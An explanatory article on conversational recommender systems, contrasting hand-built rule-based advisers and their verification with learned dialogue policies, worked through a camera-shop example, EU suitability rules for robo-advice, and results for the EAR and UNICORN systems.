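# Learned Conversational Recommenders and the Problem of Guaranteeing Their Behaviour

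## What a conversational recommender is and what a guarantee about it could mean

A conversational recommender is software that helps a person find or choose something, such as a film, a restaurant, a laptop or an investment fund, through a dialogue of several turns. Ordinary recommender systems, such as those behind the suggestions on a streaming site's front page, work from records of what people watched or bought before and don't let the person reply. A conversational recommender asks what the person wants now, makes a suggestion, and uses the person's reaction to make the next one.

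Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems*, trace the idea to the late 1970s, when Elaine Rich envisioned a computerised librarian that would ask readers about their personality and tastes before suggesting a book. From the mid-1990s researchers built web systems that showed a product early on and let the customer respond with ready-made criticisms such as "cheaper". People wrote the dialogue steps and recommendation rules for these systems by hand. Most recent research concerns learned systems, in which engineers fit some or all of this behaviour to data. End-to-end systems learn the most, mapping the dialogue so far directly to the next reply with few or no hand-written steps. *Retrieval Augmented Conversational Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the latest shift, to large language models (programs trained on huge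 amounts of text to produce more of it), which made dialogue more capable and captured preferences more precisely.

A shop or bank that wants to put such a system in front of customers also needs to know what it can promise about the replies before anyone has seen them. The answer depends on how the system came to behave as it does and on what counts as a promise.

There is no generally accepted definition of a conversational recommender. Jannach and colleagues offer a workable one: software that supports its users in "achieving recommendation-related goals through a multi-turn dialogue". This excludes the 1960s chat program ELIZA, which held dialogues but was not meant to help with recommendations. It also excludes a voice assistant that names a restaurant but does not retain the request, since there is no multi-turn dialogue. The definition does not require natural language, so a web form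 with buttons can qualify.

### One turn in a camera shop

A shop might sell eight cameras that differ in whether they are waterproof, have a zoom lens, and have a viewfinder, with one camera for each combination. Its adviser program can ask about one of these features or recommend a camera. A customer types that she wants something for snorkelling.

The first part of the system turns the user's raw sentence into a structured record. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) describes the usual steps: converting speech to text where necessary, picking out named things such as brands or film titles, recognising the intent (the purpose of the utterance, such as stating a preference or rejecting an item) and extracting its attributes. For the snorkeller, the record might read "stating a preference; waterproof: yes". Customers have many more intents. *Conversational Recommendation*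 (Jannach and Chen, 2022) reproduces a list of 15 from conversations about films, including asking for something similar, objecting to one feature of a suggestion and mentioning that one has already seen the film.

The record then goes into the dialogue state, which is the system's account of what the two sides have said and what the user seems to want. In the camera shop, the state needs only three entries, each set to yes, no or unknown, which makes 27 possible states. The snorkeller has changed the state from "unknown, unknown, unknown" to "yes, unknown, unknown". A realistic state holds more, such as the items the system has already suggested or preferences from earlier visits.

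The dialogue policy determines the next move from the state. Here the system could ask about the zoom, ask about the viewfinder, or risk a recommendation immediately. The policy may be a set of handwritten rules or a trained function, and this choice accounts for much of the difference between hand-built and learned systems.

If the policy chooses to recommend, the recommendation engine takes the recorded preferences and the catalogue (the fixed set of items the system may recommend) and returns one item or a ranked list. Four cameras fit the snorkeller's single answer. A second answer would leave two, and a third would leave one. Engines use explicit rules, models trained on other people's ratings, or both. Jannach and Chen think that finding suitable items is probably one of the easier parts of the job, provided the preferences are already known.

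Finally, the system turns the move and its content into a reply, either by filling in a template ("Do you need a zoom?") or by generating new text. Generated text can introduce new errors. If the engine picks the right camera but the reply adds that the camera works at a depth of forty metres, a figure that appears nowhere in the shop's data, the customer reads a false statement even though every earlier part worked.

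A failure can start in any of these parts. Jannach notes that a customer may leave because of a garbled sentence, a misread intent, a clumsy response or a poor suggestion. In an end-to-end system, the boundaries between the parts largely disappear inside one model. Some current designs keep these boundaries. In *Memory-Aware Multi-Agent Architecture with LLM-based Orchestration for Conversational Recommendation*, de Castro, Silva and colleagues (2026) use language models to coordinate intent refinement, search query construction and the flow of the interaction. The parts are best read as jobs, and one model may do several of them.

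### Hard guarantees, statistical guarantees and measured failure rates

A hard guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds in every dialogue the proof's assumptions cover. In the camera shop, such a proof could show that the adviser never recommends a camera that contradicts a customer's answer, as long as the customer answers each question with a plain yes or no.

A statistical guarantee is a proven limit on how often a specified failure occurs, given assumptions about the data. The shop might be able to say with 95% confidence that the adviser contradicts an answer in at most 1% of dialogues, provided future customers resemble those in its sample.

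The adviser contradicted a customer three times in 200 recorded dialogues, so its measured failure rate is 1.5%. This rate describes only those 200 dialogues and, on its own, does not guarantee anything about the next one.

The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, makes a similar distinction between worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and testing. It rates probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems but warns that they can miss rare events. They can also hide who bears the failures. A failure rate of one dialogue in a hundred is less tolerable if nearly all the failures affect customers who write in their second language.

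Hard guarantees hold only under their assumptions. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), formal verification gives certainty about every case within a given model, and the guarantee is only as good as the model. The proof doesn't cover a camera customer who replies "a zoom, but only if it isn't heavy", or who changes her mind at the third question. Measured rates can mislead if the sample doesn't represent real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that tests of learned systems have to cover the conditions of use and also reproduce their statistical proportions. If the shop's own staff typed those 200 dialogues, knowing that exactly three features matter, then 1.5% is the rate for staff and may not hold for customers.

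It is tempting to rank the three, with proof at the top. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which deals with AI in safety-critical work, shows where the ranking holds and where it breaks. Suppose a checker lets an output through only when it can establish that the output satisfies a specification *S*, and suppose the checker is never wrong. Write *E* for the event that an output gets through. Then

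P(not *S* | *E*) = 0,

so for that specification the checker beats any statistical bound on errors among accepted outputs. The equation puts no limit on how many outputs the checker turns away. An adviser that recommended a camera to one customer in a thousand and stayed silent with the rest could satisfy it perfectly. Nor does the comparison carry over from one specification to another. A proof that the adviser only ever names cameras the shop sells is not stronger than a 99% bound on the share of customers who get a camera that suits them. The two statements concern different things, and most customers would probably prefer the second.

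### What someone might want guaranteed

So the property matters as much as the kind of guarantee. For a conversational recommender, these are some obvious candidates:

| Property | As a condition on the dialogue | A breach in the camera shop |
|---|---|---|
| Only catalogue items | Every recommended item is in the catalogue | The adviser praises a ninth camera, which does not exist |
| No breach of a stated requirement | Every recommended item meets all requirements the customer has stated and not withdrawn | The snorkeller gets a camera that leaks |
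| No repeated suggestion | No item appears as a recommendation twice | The adviser offers a camera again after she turned it down |
| Always a reply | A reply follows every message within a set time | She asks about the zoom and the dialogue stops |
| A suitable choice | No agreed condition | She buys a camera that is wrong for her |

Jannach and Chen report that repeated recommendations, ignored questions and abrupt endings are among the typical faults of two learned film recommenders.

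The first four properties are mostly easy to state, but the second is harder than it looks. The policy and the engine receive only what the input part recorded of the customer's words. If she writes "it won't be going near water" and the system records "waterproof: yes", the adviser can follow its dialogue state exactly and still ignore what she said. A proof about the policy covers only the recorded requirement, which may differ from the one the customer stated and cares about.

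The properties can also conflict. Suppose she has answered all three questions, so that exactly one camera fits, and she rejects it. The adviser must not repeat that camera or offer any of the other seven, since each of those violates something she asked for, but it must still reply. It needs another kind of move, such as saying that nothing fits or asking which requirement she would give up. The adviser as first described can only ask about features and recommend, so its designer would have to add such a move before anyone could prove all four properties together.

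It is harder to define a suitable choice. Defining it as a camera that matches the customer's answers only restates the second property. A camera could then count as suitable even if the customer asked for a viewfinder because it sounded professional and now leaves the camera at home because it is too bulky. If a camera is suitable whenever the customer accepts it, an adviser that talks people into things does very well. The definition perhaps closest to what people mean is the camera she would have picked after a month with each of the eight, but nobody will ever observe that choice.

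Jannach and colleagues point out that people may construct their preferences only while deciding, as they find out what is on offer. In that case, there are no fixed preferences at the start of the dialogue for a proof to refer to, and the recommender's own questions help to shape them. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) makes a related point about software in general, that what people expect of real systems rests on unspoken, personal and subjective knowledge that is largely unavailable to formal analysis. One can still define a stand-in for suitability and prove things about it, but how well it captures actual suitability is a matter of judgement that no proof about the software will settle.

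### The trade-off, and a duty that gives it force

Jannach and Chen describe two extreme ways to build a conversational recommender. At one extreme, people explicitly encode all the knowledge that the dialogue and recommendations require, which makes the system entirely deterministic. At the other, the system learns everything from recorded conversations between humans. Various existing systems fall between the two. Learning avoids knowledge engineering, the expert work of writing rules and revising them whenever the products change, and it may let the system handle situations that its designers did not list. But a learned system usually has no quality guarantees, because its responses "are not entirely predictable". For applications that require such guarantees, such as those in health and finance, Jannach and Chen consider the engineered extreme desirable or even required.

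A predictable recommender can still give bad advice. A hand-built adviser with a wrong rule gives the same bad advice to every customer who triggers it, but its owners have a chance to find the rule by reading. The trade-off never depended on clumsy dialogue, so it remains even though dialogue has become much more capable since the paper appeared in 2022, when GPT-3 was the language model to cite. Shaw, speaking in July 2026, still describes the foundation of generative AI as statistical rather than formal.

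In finance, the need for predictability is partly legal. Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires a firm that gives investment advice to find out about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance), so that it can recommend suitable products. Before the transaction, the firm must normally give a retail client a statement that specifies the advice and explains how it meets the client's preferences, objectives and other characteristics.

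This also applies to software. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) define robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management provided wholly or partly through an automated or semi-automated tool that clients use. A chatbot that recommends funds to individual clients seems to fit this definition. ESMA (2024) later confirmed that it expects firms using AI to meet the same MiFID II requirements. A reform of the retail investor rules is stalled for now. Parliament rejected the negotiated text in November 2026 and the file is now with the Council, according to the *Plenary round-up* (2026) from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS).

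Under the 2023 guidelines every recommendation must be suitable, including a recommendation to hold a product or not to buy one. Read literally, this requires the last property in the table to hold in every dialogue. The guidelines give no formula for suitability, but they list things that may bear on it, such as a new child, an insecure job or a planned house purchase. They warn that a tool that sorts clients into broad classes is unfit for the purpose. They also tell firms not to suggest that the client decides whether a product is suitable, which rules out the convenient option of defining a suitable recommendation as one the client accepts.

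ESMA's expectations for the algorithms themselves are more modest and practical. Firms should document the algorithms' design, with decision trees or decision rules where relevant, keep test plans and results, monitor the advice, and have procedures for detecting and handling errors, which may include suspending the service if an error is likely to produce unsuitable advice. Most of these are ways to measure and manage failures, but the duty they support allows none. If a bank measures a 1% failure rate for its adviser, the figure is useful, but it also means that about one client in a hundred in the sample got advice the bank should not have given.

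Two further expectations affect the choice between writing rules and learning them. The staff who define an automated adviser should understand the rationale, risks and rules behind its algorithms, and the firm's records must let it trace why it gave a particular piece of advice. The firm can look up the rule that fired in a hand-built adviser, but with an end-to-end system it has only the transcript and the model's learned parameters.

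## How hand-built systems work, what they cost and what can be checked

A firm can look up the rule behind a piece of advice only if someone has written it down. ADVISOR SUITE, a toolkit that researchers at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria had commercialised by 2004, shows what writing such rules involves. Companies used it to build online advisers on cameras, investments, holidays, wine and cigars. *An Integrated Environment for the Development of Knowledge-Based Recommender Applications* (Felfernig, Friedrich and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar environment named CWAdvisor. Later work from Klagenfurt cites this paper as an account of ADVISOR SUITE, so the two names seem to refer to the same system or close versions of it.

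The customer uses this kind of adviser through a series of web forms. She picks her answers from lists, so she never has to type a sentence, and the program chooses the next page. At the end she gets a ranked list of products with reasons.

### Pages, rules and scores

Domain experts, who know the products but usually can't program, draw the dialogue as a graph. Each node is a page with one or more questions, and each arrow between pages carries a condition on the customer's answers so far. In an example from *ADVISOR SUITE* (Jannach and Kreutler, 2004), a customer who knows little about the field goes to a page of introductory material. The software turns the drawing into a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed list of states and can move only along listed transitions. The automaton is the dialogue policy, and anyone at the firm can print and read it.

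Jannach and Kreutler (2007), in *Rapid Development of Knowledge-Based Conversational Recommender Applications with ADVISOR SUITE*, considered a looser design in which experts would write only the preconditions of each page and a rule engine would work out their order during the conversation. They accepted that this would be more flexible, but thought that experts would soon lose track of it and that it would be harder to test.

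Filter rules determine which products remain at the end. Each rule links a fact about the customer to a property of the product. For example, if she needs high-quality prints, the camera must have more than 5 megapixels, and she doesn't need to know what a megapixel is. The system infers some facts from other answers instead of asking directly. An investment adviser works out how much risk a client can accept this way, because a client who misjudged her own tolerance would get an inadequate proposal.

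The program collects every rule whose condition the customer meets and combines them into one query to the product database. A shop might want a guarantee that the adviser recommends only catalogue items. This design provides one, as long as somebody keeps the data current, because a query can return only products in the database.

The camera shop needs six filter rules, two for each feature. A "yes" keeps only the cameras with the feature, a "no" keeps only those without it, and "don't mind" triggers no rule. The dialogue graph is three question pages in a row, followed by a results page.

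Several cameras may survive the filters. To put them in order, ADVISOR SUITE uses multi-attribute utility theory, a standard way to combine scores on different criteria into one number:

*v*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ vᵢ*(*x*), where Σ *wᵢ* = 1.

Here *x* is a camera, *vᵢ*(*x*) is its score on one dimension of interest, such as economy or mobile use, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that dimension for this customer. The expert defines the scores once for all customers, and further rules derive the weights from each customer's answers.

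If the snorkeller doesn't mind about the zoom or the viewfinder, she could have any of four waterproof cameras. The one with a zoom but no viewfinder scores 5 for economy and 7 for mobile use, and the one with a viewfinder but no zoom scores 8 and 4. If her weights are 0.3 for economy and 0.7 for mobile use, the zoom camera ranks higher, with 6.4 to 5.2. With the weights reversed, the viewfinder camera ranks higher, with 6.8 to 5.6.

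### When no product fits

A customer with enough requirements can filter out the whole catalogue. For example, if the shop has sold its last waterproof camera with a zoom and no viewfinder, a customer who asks for that combination will get no results.

Jannach's *ADVISOR SUITE A knowledge-based sales advisory system* describes how the engine relaxes the requirements when no product passes every filter rule. The expert gives each rule a priority, and the engine drops the least important rules first until it has enough products to show. The 2007 version looks for products that meet as many of the customer's requirements as possible.

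In the camera shop, the expert might rank the waterproof rules highest and the viewfinder rules lowest. The engine would then drop the viewfinder rule and offer the waterproof zoom camera that does have a viewfinder. If the expert had set a minimum of two suggestions, the engine would also have dropped the zoom rule and offered all three remaining waterproof cameras.

Either way, the adviser recommends something that breaches a requirement the customer stated and has not withdrawn. ADVISOR SUITE does make the breach visible, because it builds its explanation from the rules it applied and the rules it dropped. The customer can then change the priorities or forbid the engine to drop a particular rule. If she forbids it to drop any rules at all, it has no product to recommend, and somebody has to write a page for that case.

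Customers seem to value being offered alternatives when no product fits. Jannach and Zanker's *Knowledge-Based Sales Advisory* draws on more than 1,500 feedback forms from a large Austrian shopping site. Whether people accepted the adviser depended heavily on whether they found it intelligent, and these alternatives were among the features that mattered most. But the priorities are only the expert's advance estimate of what customers will give up. Jannach and Zanker suggested adjusting them using logs of real sessions, which would make this part of the system learned.

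### What the work costs

The Klagenfurt group had built around two dozen advisers by 2006 and more than thirty by 2007. Each contained little knowledge. Jannach reports twenty to thirty questions in most domains and a few dozen rules. An adviser with few rules can still be good, and human judges have rated a small rule-based film recommender above two learned ones.

Most of the labour goes into working out the rules with the people who know them. A project starts with a workshop for managers, sales and marketing staff, IT staff and possible users. They sketch the questions and the products, sometimes directly in the tool, which can generate a working prototype during the workshop. Jannach and Kreutler expect the group to revise most of this first model later. Experts and programmers then work in parallel over several rounds of modelling and testing. The experts tend to work by trial and error,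 writing a rule and immediately looking at the recommendations it produces.

In nearly all the projects, the experts needed a knowledge engineer, a specialist who turns know-how into formal rules, at least during the first rounds. Some experts later managed without one. Language models can now draft such rules too, but someone still has to check the drafts.

None of these accounts gives a development time for a whole project. The nearest figure is Jannach's remark that in most cases the team could define the initial rules and dialogue flow in "a few workshop days". That excludes later rounds, web pages, importing product data and testing, so it can't support a comparison with the cost of training a learned system. *Knowledge Engineering for Configuration Systems* (Friedrich, Jannach and colleagues, 2014) covers configurators, which are programs that assemble a valid product from parts. It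 describes the savings from such methods as hard to quantify in general, but includes one anecdote about a telecommunications team that estimated explicit constraints had cut the cost of developing its configurator by up to 60%.

Rules for technical products, such as what counts as a high resolution, needed revision only a few times a year. The product data were a bigger problem because shops' records were often incomplete or wrong. Jannach and Zanker describe manual maintenance as intractable in practice for fast-moving goods like consumer electronics.

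Much larger rule sets are harder to maintain. Friedrich and colleagues cite R1, also known as XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure its machines. After ten years it had more than 10,000 rules, and about 40% of the rules changed each year. At that size, this is about 4,000 rules a year, and changing any of them could break others.

### Finding faults before customers do

The camera adviser is small enough to check completely. Three questions with three possible answers give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 complete answer sets, and a program can run the filter rules on all of them in an instant. With all eight cameras in stock, every set returns something:

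| Features the customer doesn't mind about | Answer sets | Cameras returned by each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 8 |
| Two | 6 | 4 |
| One | 12 | 2 |
| None | 8 | 1 |

When the waterproof zoom camera without a viewfinder sells out, eight of the 27 sets return one fewer camera. Seven of those still return at least one. Only one set (waterproof yes, zoom yes, viewfinder no) returns nothing, and the check finds this before a customer is affected. A second run with relaxation switched on shows that all 27 sets then produce a recommendation.

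This result is a hard guarantee for every customer who completes the form, as long as the stock and the rules don't change. If the matching camera with a viewfinder sells out too, three sets come back empty, including the one for a customer who wants a waterproof zoom camera and has no preference about the viewfinder. The shop should repeat the check whenever its stock changes.

Real advisers are too large for this method. Twenty questions with three answers each give about 3.5 billion answer sets, which a program testing a million a second would finish in an hour. Thirty such questions give about 206 trillion, which would take the same program six and a half years. In practice, each customer sees only some of the questions, which reduces the number of cases. ADVISOR SUITE's test environment reduces it further through equivalence partitioning, sorting inputs into groups that the system should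 treat alike and testing examples from each group.

Another approach is to look for faults in the structure of the dialogue graph. *Automated debugging of recommender user interface descriptions* (Felfernig, Friedrich and colleagues, 2007) defines three conditions for a well-formed graph. Extensibility requires that every path a customer can follow to a non-final page has at least one exit compatible with the conditions along the way. Determinism requires that no customer qualifies for two exits from the same page at once. Accessibility requires that each exit has at least one possible path that leads to it and satisfies its condition.

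Their example is a small investment adviser with two faults. The first is that an expert who wants advice on anything longer than a short-term investment reaches a page that asks whether she has funds available, and she cannot leave that page because an expert cannot meet the conditions on either exit. The second is that one of those exits can never be used, because it requires average knowledge and no customer with average knowledge can reach the page.

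The engineer can easily see that something is wrong here, but it is harder to tell which condition to change. Felfernig and colleagues use model-based diagnosis, a technique that engineers first developed to find faulty components in circuits. The program looks for conflict sets, which are minimal groups of conditions that cannot all be kept if the graph is to be well formed. It then looks for the smallest group of conditions that includes at least one member of every conflict set. In the investment adviser, with the conditions numbered from 1 to 11, the conflict sets are {2, 11}, {7, 9}, {2, 9} and {1, 9}. No single condition appears in all four, but conditions 2 and 9 together cover them, and so do 9 and 11. The engineer must then decide which pair reflects the real mistake.

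The search is fast enough to run while someone edits the graph. It took just under four seconds for 40 transitions and ten conflicts, the top of the range that Felfernig and colleagues regard as typical. They also ran an experiment with 40 computer science students and three faulty graphs simplified from commercial projects. Students who had to find the fault and then choose repairs took an average of 111 seconds on the smallest graph and 246 on the largest. Students given the diagnosis took 71 and 72 seconds. The largest graph had only 11 transitions, so the time saved on a real project may well be greater. However, real engineers also have to think up their own repairs, while the students chose from a list.

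Filter rules can be wrong even if the graph is sound. Two rules may contradict each other, so that no product satisfies both. A rule may also be consistent with all the others but still wrong. A program can detect this second kind of error only if somebody supplies examples of right answers.

Friedrich and colleagues show how such examples locate a fault. A computer shop sells two kinds of motherboard, silver and diamond, and two kinds of processor, and each board is incompatible with one of the processors. The shop adds a universal board that takes both processors, but the engineer forgets to add it to the rule that lists the kinds of board. A positive test case describes something the rules must allow, here both processors on one board, but the rules reject it. The incomplete list and the two incompatibility rules together produce the contradiction, and removing any one of the three would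 resolve it.

A negative test case describes something the rules must forbid, such as both processors on a silver or diamond board. With this case added, removing either incompatibility rule is no longer enough to fix the rules, because the positive case could then pass only by putting both processors on such a board. The incomplete list is therefore the only fault that could explain the failure by itself.

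In general, a set of rules *S* is a possible diagnosis of a rule base *KB* if, for every positive case *c*⁺,

(*KB* − *S*) together with *c*⁺ and the negation of every negative case

is free of contradiction. The method relies on the test cases being right. If an expert enters a wrong one, the program will point to perfectly good rules.

Stored cases also protect against new mistakes. Friedrich and colleagues note that errors typically enter a rule base when someone updates or extends it. After each change, the engineer can rerun old cases whose results should still hold and look for differences, which software developers call regression testing. The camera shop could store the answers to all 27 sets. Later tools extended some of these checks. Reiterer's *An Integrated Knowledge Engineering Environment for Constraint-based Recommender Systems* describes a wiki-based editor that detects redundant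 rules as well as faulty ones.

### A specified response to everything

The companies that built telephone dialogue systems in the 2000s aimed for a standard that Pieraccini and Huerta (2008), in *Where Do We Go from Here?*, call "VUI completeness", where VUI stands for voice user interface. The designers must explicitly specify what the system does in every situation, or class of situations, that may arise. In their words, "No unpredictable user input should ever lead to unforeseeable behaviour." Every call must end either with the caller completing the task as designed or with a fallback, such as a transfer to a human operator.

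By 2008 a full specification was standard in commercial projects. It consisted of a graph of all the dialogue states, with tables for the details of each state, the exact wording of every prompt and the kinds of utterance the system would accept. The specification also had a contractual purpose, since the client paying for the system signed it off.

A graph can meet all three conditions for being well-formed and still fall short of this standard. Extensibility requires each path to have some continuation, but not one for every answer. The first page of the investment adviser lets customers describe their knowledge as beginner, average or expert, but the exits from that page cover only beginners and experts. A customer who chooses "average" cannot continue, yet the page passes the extensibility test because the other two answers have exits. A designer who worked through every answer on every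 page would find the gap.

Completeness is a modest standard in another way, because a system can meet it by using the fallback. A telephone system that transferred every caller to an operator after the greeting would be VUI-complete. The principle rules out surprises but does not require the system to do much without help.

*Koba4MS* (Felfernig, 2005) argues that recommendations of financial products and the explanations for them must be correct in every case, partly for legal reasons, and that only explicitly represented knowledge can meet this requirement. Here "correct" means matching the customer's stated requirements, so a program can check correctness. The duty of suitability in European law requires more, since a fund can match everything a client typed into a form and still be wrong for them if they are about to buy a house.

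### Where the checks stop

All these methods compare the system with its own rules or with examples from the experts who wrote those rules. A rule requiring more than 5 megapixels for good prints may have been sensible in 2007. If nobody revised it, it would still pass every check today, but it would filter out hardly anything.

Errors in the ranking are even harder to catch, because its numbers are matters of judgement. In one of Jannach and Kreutler's examples, a customer sets a price limit of €200 in a range of cameras that cost up to €240, and a rule sets the customer's interest in economy to 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. That seems high for somebody prepared to pay close to the top price, though the expert may have had a reason. No consistency check will flag the number, because it contradicts nothing.

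Evidence that the advice suits people has to come from those people. Jannach reports a survey of more than 1,600 users of one adviser, in which around 90% appreciated the quality of the recommendations. This is encouraging, but the survey didn't measure how their purchases turned out.

Sales figures are harder still to interpret, partly because an adviser with bad rules might shift sales as much as one with good rules. After an online cigar shop introduced a virtual adviser in 2003, lesser-known brands that it recommended entered the shop's top ten. Jannach and Zanker take this as evidence that the adviser influenced customers, though the correlation between recommendations followed and additional sales was below 0.4.

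The checks do not cover what customers say in their own words. ADVISOR SUITE's designers deliberately left out free-text input. They argued that newcomers to a subject often don't know what to ask, and that people may think a program is more intelligent than it is if it accepts ordinary sentences. Leaving out free text also keeps the number of possible inputs finite, which the check of 27 answer sets requires.

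Pieraccini and Huerta describe a compromise used by telephone helplines. Callers explain their problem in their own words, and a statistical classifier, a program trained on examples, assigns each utterance to one of a fixed number of categories. The dialogue then follows a graph, as before. The camera shop could do the same, but its check of the 27 answer sets would then cover only what the classifier recorded, which may differ from what the customer meant.

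Pieraccini and Huerta found that research systems that let users say anything at any point were rarely VUI-complete. These systems have too many possible combinations of inputs, dialogue states and outputs for anyone to list, so there is no complete specification for a client to sign.

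## How dialogue policies are learned and which engineering work this removes

When a dialogue policy is learned, engineers supply a score for good and bad outcomes, a collection of recorded conversations, or written instructions to a language model, and software works out the individual moves. This input is much shorter than a full specification.

An early motive for learning dialogue policies from data was to reduce cost. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) describe flowchart systems as expensive to build, and often fragile because speech recognisers of the time still got 15% to 30% of words wrong in places such as cars. They wanted to use data to reduce the cost of "laboriously hand-crafting complex dialogue managers".

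### The camera shop as a decision process

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of repeated choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which give the chance of moving to state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. It also has a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for each action and a discount *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The next state may depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to hold everything from the dialogue that still matters. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

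E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …].

In the camera shop, the states are the 27 possible records of the customer's answers, plus one for the end of the dialogue. The actions are to ask about a feature or to recommend a camera. Suppose each customer wants exactly one of the eight cameras, with all eight equally likely, and answers truthfully. The shop's owner allows one recommendation per dialogue and sets the reward at +10 for an accepted camera and −4 for a rejected one. The owner also subtracts *c* for each question, because questions try people's patience. Future rewards are not discounted for now (*γ* = 1).

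If *n* cameras still fit, a recommendation succeeds with probability 1/*n*, so its expected reward is 14/*n* − 4. The rest follows by working backwards from the end. Write *V*ₖ for the best expected total when *k* features are still unknown. Then *V*₀ = 10 and

*V*ₖ = max(14/2ᵏ − 4, *V*ₖ₋₁ − *c*).

This is a small case of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.

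| Features unknown | Recommend now | Ask, if *c* = 4 | Ask, if *c* = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −2.25 | −2 | −3.5 |

With a penalty of 4 per question, the best policy asks all three questions, for a total reward of −2, compared with −2.25 for recommending a camera immediately. With a penalty of 4.5, it recommends a camera without asking any questions. The switch happens at about 4.08, and the best policy never asks only one or two questions, whatever the penalty.

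The snorkeller opened by saying she needed a waterproof camera, so only two features are unknown, and with a penalty of 4.5 per question the policy asks her about both. A customer who has only said hello gets a random camera instead. Nobody wrote a rule to treat them differently, and an owner who thought 4.5 was a reasonable penalty might not have expected it.

The discount and the available actions matter just as much. With *c* = 4 and a discount of 0.9, asking all three questions is worth −3.55, so the policy stops asking. If the owner adds a "goodbye" action with a reward of 0, the best policy at either value of *c* uses it on everyone who hasn't yet stated a preference, because 0 is higher than any negative total. The calculation is correct in each case, but the settings don't match what the owner wanted.

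### When the system may have misheard

So far the adviser has known exactly what the customer said. Young and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state is hidden and the system receives only noisy observations of it. The definition gains a set of observations, the probability of each observation in each state, and an initial belief. A belief *b* assigns a probability to every possible state. After action *a* and observation *o*, the system updates it:

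*b*′(*s*′) = *η P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*),

where *η* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the shop starts serving customers by telephone, and its speech recogniser confuses yes and no 20% of the time. The adviser asks whether the camera must be waterproof, and the recogniser returns "yes". The adviser's belief that the customer wants a waterproof camera rises from 50% to 80%. If it asks again, a second "yes" would raise the belief to 94%, but a "no" would return it to 50%. The policy now has to balance the extra turn needed to repeat a question against the risk of acting on a misheard answer.

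This flexibility makes the problem larger, because a belief can take any value between 0 and 1 and there is no longer a list of 27 states to check. Young and colleagues note that even a moderately large system can have more than 10¹⁰ states, as many actions and as many observations, so exact solutions can't be computed in practice. Practical systems keep only the likeliest interpretations, or track different parts of the user's goal separately. They also need far more practice conversations than real users will volunteer for, so researchers write programs called user simulators that take the customer's role.

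### One turn with a trained questioner

The camera shop problem is small enough for a person to solve on paper. *Estimation-Action-Reflection* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2020) uses 70,311 businesses from the review site Yelp, which is too many to work through by hand. Its system, EAR, uses reinforcement learning, trying moves in many dialogues and gradually favouring those that lead to higher reward.

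Take a customer who opens by asking for a Mexican restaurant, and suppose that 40 places fit. EAR first estimates how much she would like each one. It represents every customer, place and attribute as a list of learned numbers and calculates

score = **u**·**v** + Σ **v**·**p**,

where **u** stands for the customer, **v** for the restaurant and each **p** for an attribute she has asked for or accepted. The first term reflects her general taste and the second how well the place suits today's request. A similar formula predicts which other attributes she will want.

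EAR then builds the dialogue state from four blocks of numbers. The first gives the entropy of each attribute among the remaining places. Entropy is highest when about half the places have the attribute, which is when asking about it rules out the most places on average. The second block holds the user's predicted preferences, the third records how the user reacted to earlier questions and suggestions, and the fourth describes how many places remain.

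A small neural network turns this state into 30 probabilities, one for each of 29 question topics and one for recommending. If EAR picks the topic "alcohol", the customer sees options such as wine, beer and whiskey and can tick several. Her answer shortens the list, and the next turn begins with new estimates. If EAR recommends, she sees ten restaurants. If she rejects them all, EAR immediately uses them as negative examples to retrain the part that scores restaurants, but it doesn't change the policy.

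During training, the reward is +1 for a success, +0.1 for an accepted attribute and −0.3 if the customer gives up. Every turn also subtracts 0.1. A question that gets a "yes" therefore nets zero, apart from the delay, while a "no" nets −0.1. This suits EAR, which narrows its list only on a "yes". In the camera shop, where a "no" rules out just as many cameras as a "yes", the same rewards would steer the adviser towards questions likely to get a "yes".

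Training uses a simulated customer who, for each recorded visit to a business, is looking for that business and says yes to its attributes. Lei and colleagues first train EAR to copy a handwritten rule. With *n* places left, the rule recommends with probability 10/max(*n*, 10), or one chance in four for 40 restaurants, and otherwise asks about the attribute with the highest entropy. Because templates handle all the language, Lei and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for real applications.

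The trained policy found strategies that nobody had written down. On Yelp data, it tended to recommend early when the candidates narrowed quickly, and if that failed, it went back to asking questions. On data about music artists, where it could only ask yes/no questions, it asked more questions before its first recommendation.

EAR's policy decides whether to recommend but leaves the choice of items to a separate component. UNICORN, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) describe in *Unified Conversational Recommendation Policy Learning via Graph-based Reinforcement Learning*, learns one policy for both. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. After each turn, training moves the estimate towards

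*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

with the maximum taken over the next possible actions *a*′. This is the camera shop's backward calculation, with estimates in place of exact values. To keep the search manageable, UNICORN considers only ten items and ten attributes at each turn.

Deng and colleagues ran both systems against the handwritten entropy rule. The figures are the share of simulated customers who got the item they were after within 15 turns:

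| Policy | Yelp, 29 topics grouped by hand | Yelp, 590 original attributes | Dresses on Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rule | 92.1% | 39.8% | 32.8% |
| EAR | 96.7% | 18.2% | 38.1% |
| UNICORN | 98.5% | 52.0% | 60.2% |

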